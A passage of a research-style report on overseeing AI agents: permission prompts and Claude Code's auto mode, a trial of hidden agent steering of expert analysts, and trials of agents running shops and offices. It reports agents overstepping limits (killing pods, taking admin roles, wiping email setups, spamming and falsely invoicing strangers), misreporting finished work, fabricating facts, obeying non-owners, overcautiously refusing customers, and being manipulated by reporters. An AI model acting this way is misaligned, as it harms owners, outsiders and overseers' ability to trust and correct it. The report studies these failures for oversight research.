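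This fallback makes sense if the person examines the action, but the tester study gives some reason to doubt that they will. Of the 937 planted commands that auto mode blocked, the testers approved 800, or 85%. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in daily use, so a fallback prompt could easily undo a correct block. However, people might pay more attention to a fallback prompt than to an ordinary one, since it is rare and follows a series of refusals. The study can't show whether they would, because its testers never knew what auto mode had decided.

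Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

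One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model approved 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, because people approved the rest after the model referred it to them. They spent longer on each prompt than the first group, about 12 seconds against 8, but there is no sign that being asked less often made them stricter.

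A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked the least, about 40%. Participants could choose "never" for any category, but 81% of their rules were "ask", and they usually said yes when the assistant asked.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant would have welcomed it. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Participants evidently distinguished mild intrusions from serious ones.

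Yan's participants, whose catch rate was 59.6%, saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The professional testers, whose catch rate was 13.6%, faced one bad command among many routine ones. Because the tasks differed so much, these results don't show that ordinary people supervise agents better than professional testers do. The contrast suggests instead that catch rates depend heavily on the setting, and that people check much better in short sessions with understandable prompts and frequent problems than in a long coding session.

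### Harm in real sessions

Neither experiment put anything real at risk. Anthropic also studied actual use of Claude Code in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

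Serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

Users chose their own setting, so the comparison wasn't randomized. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved more live databases and other systems where serious harm is possible. The bias could also go the other way if people gave auto mode the longer jobs, which have more chances to go wrong. Many users also have standing rules that approve commands for them, so a person didn't necessarily read every command in the manual sessions.

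The percentages are also hard to compare because they refer to flagged sessions, not all sessions. For example, manual and auto mode could each have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two settings were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions behind either figure, so outsiders can't rule this out.

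The comparison is still a useful check on the tester study because it has different weaknesses. Real users had their own work at stake, and nobody had planted the harms. If auto mode were much worse in practice than manual approval, the figures would probably show some sign of it. But they can't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In the first, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, late in a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role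 with full administrative control of the cloud account. After each block, the agent found a safer approach or consulted the user.

The company picked these examples, so they aren't evidence of how often auto mode succeeds. But the first two, like the uploaded passwords, are harms that a review of the finished work would have caught too late.

### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve an action every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior. He considers auto mode a better solution, but is concerned that it still allowed 11% of the planted commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants independent confirmation of the results on it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could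 cause harm.

Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its March post called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all the checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. The August headline figures, including a human catch rate of 13.6%, obscure this distinction. The tester study measured how people typically answer prompts, and it has no estimate for an engineer who examines three commands a week on a system she knows well. The advice is reasonable if the reviewer really works like that, but the early-session figure of 17% suggests that having few prompts to review doesn't guarantee careful review.

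A user who follows this advice in auto mode can add a rule that Claude Code must ask before, for example, running any command that changes the live system. According to Anthropic's documentation, such rules apply before the automated reviewer, so the user's answer replaces the automated check. If the user approves the command without reading it, nothing else checks it. A team can rely less on either check by withholding the production credentials from the agent and having an engineer run the final command.

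## Experiments on judging an agent's advice and finished work

An agent should refuse a dangerous command, but much of its work has no single right answer. An agent that analyzes sales data has to pick a time period, a comparison group and a way to handle missing records, and two competent analysts might pick differently. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts make these decisions themselves, while the agent writes the code and does the calculations.

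Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomized trial of that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). All three did the work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code on invented data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it. The board was looking for a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity.

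The analysts therefore had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Change over time in enrolled farms against change in the others | Level of productivity in each group, adjusted for other differences |
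| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Both options were defensible for each analytical choice. But each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so the choices could determine whether the result met the board's threshold.

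For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly favored the other option. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its views, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

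Because a coin flip decided which side the agent took, any agreement beyond 50% had to come from the agent's influence. In ordinary work, an analyst and an agent may also agree because they both recognize the better method.

### How far the analysts followed

The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions. This rate would result if the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent half the time (72% + 14% = 86%). In the registered version of the result, an option was likewise 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative.

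Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four such effects, meaning they had filed a plan for measuring them. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed.

| What the agent's lean might change | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether analysts abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
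| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether analysts recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The effects on the recommendation and on going against one's own estimate are not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. A trial of 50 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so the agent may still have directly influenced the recommendation. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration makes it easier to choose a hypothesis to fit the data, but it could hardly explain a gap of 72 points.

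The agent could still influence the recommendation indirectly. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue from the four analytical leans alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They hadn't registered this analysis and call it exploratory, and a prediction fitted to a few dozen cases may do worse on new ones. But the mechanism is plausible. If one set of analytical choices gives a gain of 2% and another gives 5% (invented figures), whoever makes those choices largely determines the recommendation.

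Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they justified those decisions, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

### Deference or reasonable persuasion

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Apart from the hidden assignment, the agent's conduct fits that description of persuasion, because its arguments were honest and its options were sound. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. The researchers suspect that many had no opinion when the agent offered one, in which case accepting a good argument wasn't foolish.

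The 15% figure is also weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. Someone who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally give the reason, and may not think to name the colleague who suggested that measure.

Other results look more like deference to the agent. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, so many analysts heard the case for only one option. Even when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, though that figure probably comes from a small number of cases because the agent usually gave its view first.

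Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". They acknowledge that they told the agent to take sides and used a single task with synthetic data, and that nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience. A farm economist with twenty years of experience might be much harder to influence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, although 50 people are too few to rule out a difference.

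The trial also had no group that heard the same arguments from a human colleague, so it can't show how much of the influence is particular to AI. Some of it surely isn't, since experts can be swayed without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Experienced real estate agents followed those prices as closely as students did, but the students admitted it and the professionals largely denied it. Experts also don't always favor a machine's opinion. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI diagnosis of a urinary infection swayed 372 Danish family doctors less than an equally informative rapid test. Unlike the analysts, who were dealing with an unfamiliar industry and could talk only to the agent,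 those doctors were judging a familiar illness and had a familiar test as the alternative.

In deciding how much oversight an agent needs, it matters most whether people would follow bad advice as readily as good. The analysts' trial contained no bad option, so it can't show how often people catch bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that did include bad options. In it, 233 people rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, such as a fitness tracker that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.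 The participants were choosing for themselves in invented scenarios, not reviewing professional work, but they were clearly willing to follow bad advice.

### What the agent's influence does to a review

A conventional output review would have passed nearly all of the analysts' influenced decisions, because they contained no mistakes. KIberblick makes the same point about software, where choosing a library or laying out a database is often a judgment call. Turner is similarly concerned that an analysis can have correct code and arithmetic but still depend on choices its author barely considered. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain how other choices would change its conclusion.

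Agents make that kind of check easy. Four decisions with two options each give 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis, and an agent could run them all. If 15 of the 16 pass the board's threshold, it hardly matters who made the choices, but if only 8 do, the board should know that before it reads a recommendation.

The problem remains even when nobody assigns the agent a side. In that case, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent may argue for its defaults less insistently than the one in the trial, so the 86% figure could overstate its influence. But if it carries out its preferred analysis without raising the alternatives, the user may never notice there was a choice. If three organizations use the same model and reach the same conclusion, they may also have far fewer than three independent opinions. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned this could produce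 a false consensus, including in AI safety research.

The analysts who used the agent still made fewer serious errors and worked faster, according to IT之家, than the eleven participants who chose to work without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI (about 6 of 11 people) and 6% of those done with it (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because participants chose their own group, the difference may partly reflect who decided to work without the agent. Even so, an organization could reasonably accept some loss of independent judgment in return for far fewer errors, provided that it doesn't count the analyst's signature as a second opinion.

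### Finding errors in an agent's record

Much finished work contains plain mistakes, and a reviewer's chance of finding them may depend on what the agent's interface shows. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how the interface affects review, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

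In the opening study, participants supervised an agent doing three jobs at once: adding a pizza to an online cart, collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could see the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots, and they could edit the plan or take over the browser. Even so, participants and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong.

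The aquarium errors were typical of those that got past participants. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them ended up with the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway. Participants found the full record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

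The researchers then tried three shorter displays of the agent's finished work. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written answer with links to the supporting screenshots. The third, which they called a specification, listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium job, an assumption might be that the family lives outside the state.

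Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Checking a wrong answer took about five minutes with the linked text, seven with the flowchart and nine with the specification. The ranking of the displays is tentative because each was used for different tasks and received about two dozen verdicts on wrong answers. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this error more likely because it can show that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread the price there.

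### A better display and the same catch rate

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer. The number of wrong answers they caught can be calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

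| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

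The new display saved time but didn't help anyone catch more errors. Its small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original display.

The change in confidence is more troubling. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident, so their doubts no longer helped identify wrong answers.

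The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green check, which encourages people to anchor on the agent's judgment. Showing results from a separate program that tested each requirement might work better, but the study didn't include such a display.

With only 12 participants, all of these differences are imprecise, and the accuracy result is compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The 54% catch rate is also specific to the setting. Participants knew that their job was to judge correctness, half the answers were wrong, and many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. These conditions help explain why the catch rate is so much higher than the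 13.6% in Anthropic's tester study.

At $50 an hour, the four minutes or so that participants spent reviewing each answer would cost a little over $3. If 5% of answers were wrong and reviewers still caught 54% of those, the review would pay for itself when a wrong answer cost more than roughly $120. That makes it unnecessary for choosing a restaurant but probably worthwhile for buying laboratory equipment. If reviewers became complacent and caught fewer errors, the break-even point would be higher.

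### What made checking better

Rewarding accuracy has some of the clearest experimental support. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With advice available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalized wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately. They also declined more often, though still far less than people without AI. The participants weren't reviewing an agent's work, but the result suggests that a reviewer with something to lose from a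 bad approval would check more carefully.

Expertise helps too, but it reduces output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output for each, so they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study doesn't prove that delegation caused the invalid solutions. It does suggest that a company that judges workers by how many tasks they finish will tend to reward those who check the agent's work least.

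Users can also reduce how much judgment they need when reviewing finished work by giving more exact instructions. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analyzed identical health data under framings that either fit or contradicted prior expectations about the result. The gap between framings in how often agents reached a given conclusion was 88 percentage points. It fell to 72 when the prompt stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the prompt also identified the measurements taken after the exposure, which can distort such an estimate. The remaining gap is still large, so precise instructions don't replace a review of the agents' choices.

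The evidence on how easily agents absorb a user's beliefs is mixed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs, and they often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, even though they were not told to seek a particular result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two coding agents estimated how immigration affects support for social policy. Their estimates barely changed when the researchers gave them an anti-immigration expectation, whereas human research teams' estimates had varied with the teams' own beliefs. It is unclear which result is typical, so a user who wants an independent analysis has good reason to leave the answer they hope for out of the prompt.

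Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They tested neither in their trial. A good test would repeat the original setup, including the coin flip, but have half of the agents present both sides to see how far the 86% falls toward 50%.

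## Trials in which agents ran businesses and offices unattended

The analysts who followed an agent's advice still had to sign the recommendation themselves. In other trials, researchers gave agents open-ended jobs, such as running a shop or handling an office's email, and let the agents' decisions take effect. These trials can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but people were nearby in all of them, and the results depend partly on what those people did.

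### A shop in an office lunchroom

In early 2025, in a test called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers on the web, kept notes on its finances and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and acted as its wholesaler without telling the agent.

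The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

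At the end of March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a fictitious meeting with that team in its notes. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

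### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop improved later that year as Anthropic made several changes. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

| Change | What it did |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) | Anthropic gives no separate estimate of the effect |
| Better tools, including customer records, a web browser and payment links | The agent could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect money before ordering |
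| A required procedure for new product requests | The agent looked up prices and delivery times before quoting them, so prices rose and waits lengthened but both became more realistic |
| A supervising agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit |

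Anthropic counts the required procedure among the most effective changes and says the research tools also helped a lot. This is plausible, because the agent's worst prices had been guesses. The procedure also takes little human effort, since it prevents bad quotes without anyone having to read them.

The supervising agent, a CEO named Seymour Cash, was much less useful. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite its CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. They also talked to each other freely, sometimes all night, including about "eternal transcendence". Unlike the automated reviewer in Claude Code, Seymour Cash read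 the other agent's arguments.

Anthropic's ranking of the changes is a judgment rather than a measurement, since the changes overlapped and no unchanged shop ran alongside for comparison. Customer behavior had also changed, because employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

A person also had to confirm every purchase, because Anthropic gave the agent no way to make payments. Employees stopped other mistakes informally. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An ordinary business can't count on someone who knows the relevant law happening to notice.

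### A store and a café with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with rent and employees. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. Luna follows events through security cameras, email and a phone line.

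By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

Luna became better known for dismissing an employee, but the details suggest it was more forgetful than ruthless. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna just gave warnings and arranged training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

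An agent named Mona runs a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it negotiated supplier contracts, hired staff and managed purchasing. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes several purchasing mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases as a "Hall of Shame".

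The employees make many decisions, although Fortune reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the arrangement as having zero human "decision-makers". A clerk at the San Francisco store told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the place himself while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores requests from Luna, the AI manager, to check the back room, because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. He still calls it a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

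The staff therefore act as unofficial reviewers, and the stores' results reflect their judgment as well as the agents'. Andon Labs formally employs the staff on guaranteed pay, which may make it easier for them to ignore a bad instruction. Workers whose income depended on the agent might be more likely to follow it.

technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company, reports that leading models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, but that the store and the café were both still losing money in September 2026. High rent and wages are part of the reason. Without a human manager running a similar shop on the same terms, it is hard to know how much of the loss to blame on the agent.

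### Online companies with a bank account

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents ran online businesses with no employees who could ignore a bad instruction. Each agent received $300 and an unlocked computer, and was told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $360 of their combined $2,100. Running the models cost another $2,800.

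One agent, built on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its service providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Another, built on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and shut down the accounts.

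The $300 budget limited what Bottleneck Labs could lose but not the harm to other people. Qwen's agent issued invoices for about 40 times its starting money. *L* in the cost formula therefore has to include losses to outsiders.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December, tested newer models under stricter rules. Three models each started five businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and the ability to start more agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

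| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. This isn't damning, because many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours. The ranking of the models is a poor measure of judgment, because the model in first place sold nothing. Losses also varied so much among businesses run by the same model that another five businesses per model could easily change the order.

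GPT-6.2 Astra applied a delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other models sent to a person, but it twice made up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date.

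How often an agent asks for help is therefore a poor guide to how well it works alone. An agent that rarely asks may be competent, or it may be making things up where another would stop. Faisal says the rules allowed no human help but also that agents passed tasks to a person, so it is unclear how independently any of them worked.

Models had done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The earlier GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with an average final balance of about $15,500. Real customers are evidently harder to win than simulated ones, although running a vending business for a year is also a different task from spending three days starting a company.

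### False reports of completion

People who leave an agent unattended often rely on its own account of what it has done, which can be unreliable. When the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents as its executives and employees, they gave him progress reports on work that nobody had done.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found a version that is harder to detect. They ran six agents for two weeks in February, four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with an email account, file storage and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite its own instructions. Each also had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and were encouraged to make them fail.

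One researcher, who wasn't the agent's owner, emailed the agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After looking for alternatives, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

An agent can report false results because the basic agent loop doesn't check the model's final message against the facts. A reply that the tests pass ends the loop whether or not the tests ran.

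The two cases call for different checks. Ratliff's agents described work that had produced nothing, so a request to see the results would have exposed them. The email agent had successfully run a real command, so somebody skimming its log would have found a drastic action that seemed to match the report. The owner discovered the truth only by checking the mailbox.

An agent's notes can preserve a false report. Claudius recorded its imaginary meeting with the security team, and an agent that later reads such a note will treat the meeting as real. It is therefore risky to rely on an agent's own memory when auditing its work.

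Businesses have some protection against misleading reports from an agent because the bank keeps a separate record of the money. Even if Luna had reported good results every week, the bank's record would have shown the balance falling to $60,000. Office work such as answering email or tidying files rarely has a comparable record, so an owner has to decide in advance what evidence would show that the work is complete, and get it from a source other than the agent.

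### Confusion about who has authority

The email agent asked for confirmation before wiping its setup, and asked again after the first yes. Both times it asked the researcher who wanted the message deleted, not the owner whose email it was about to disable. Requiring approval for an action protects an owner only if the agent asks someone with the authority to approve it.

Shapira and colleagues found that the agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. Its refusal evidently depended on how the request was worded, not on who was asking.

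Shapira and colleagues describe five attempts at manipulation that the agents resisted, including a request for help in faking the sender of an email. The agents were better at recognizing an obviously bad request than at noticing that an ordinary one came from the wrong person.

Claudius had the same weakness. During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, an employee persuaded Claudius that a whole department had voted for one option, and it ended up announcing that a staff member was now the company's actual CEO. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, and they manipulated Claudius into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. Among other tricks, they forged a document in which a board suspended the supervising agent's powers.

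A coding agent can usually tell more easily whose instructions to follow, because it works for one user, whose messages reach it separately from web pages and files. An office agent hears from its owner, customers, colleagues and strangers, often through the same channels, and a displayed name is weak evidence of who sent a message. Better judgment in the model would help, but fixed limits are more dependable. If the harness had accepted destructive commands only after approval from the owner's verified account, no conversation with a stranger could have led the agent to wipe the email setup.

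### Persistence in a bad plan

Ratliff once made a joke to his agents about a company outing, and they exchanged about 150 messages planning it. A group of people would soon have gone back to work or asked whether he was serious. When agents write to one another, each message can prompt another reply, so the conversation may continue until something outside it stops it. Claudius and its supervisor also kept replying to each other through the night, and Anthropic had to give them more forceful instructions to make them stop.

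Other agents kept pursuing a goal after losing their means of achieving it. When service providers blocked Qwen's emails, the agent found another way to ask strangers for money, without reconsidering whether they wanted to hear from it. Trying another method often works well in Claude Code, but when no one is there to judge the new method, it may be worse than the old one.

Agents also persist in doing too little. Almost every agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Luna kept issuing warnings about lateness long after a human manager would probably have acted. Shapira and colleagues' agents could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently.

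This is probably the easiest of the recurring faults to catch, because anyone who looks will notice an endless conversation or a two-day silence, even without expert knowledge. A limit on messages or spending would stop the conversation automatically, and a five-minute daily check would catch the silence, though neither would reveal that an agent had forwarded the wrong email.

### How far the trials apply to newer models and ordinary offices

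None of these trials can give an error rate. *Agents of Chaos* identified at least ten significant security breaches, but Shapira and colleagues designed it to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Its twenty participants were looking for weaknesses, so they would find more in two weeks than an ordinary office would. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software was faulty. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to requests than about what they do when left entirely alone.

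Publicity can make the results look worse or better than they would in an ordinary business. Both agents faced unusual customers, because Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius for fun and a store with an AI manager attracts reporters. But an audience also points out mistakes, and the onion contract might have gone ahead in a less closely watched business. The funniest stories also spread furthest, though a less amusing error, such as one in a supplier's contract, could cost more than the 120 eggs did.

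Andon Labs runs its businesses on a platform called Pion, which it now offers to outsiders through a waiting list. According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of neglected AI businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring must be in place first. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in Pion, but the results it has published are unflattering.

The newest models have improved in some respects. Faisal's account of the December trial describes nothing like Claudius inventing a colleague or claiming to be a man in a blazer, and Claude Fable 5.2 made real sales to strangers. But Gemini 4 Neon still made up facts when a form required them, and GPT-6.2 Astra still followed a rule so strictly that it defeated the rule's purpose. A 77-hour trial is also too short to show whether an agent would forget its own policy after several months, as Luna did.

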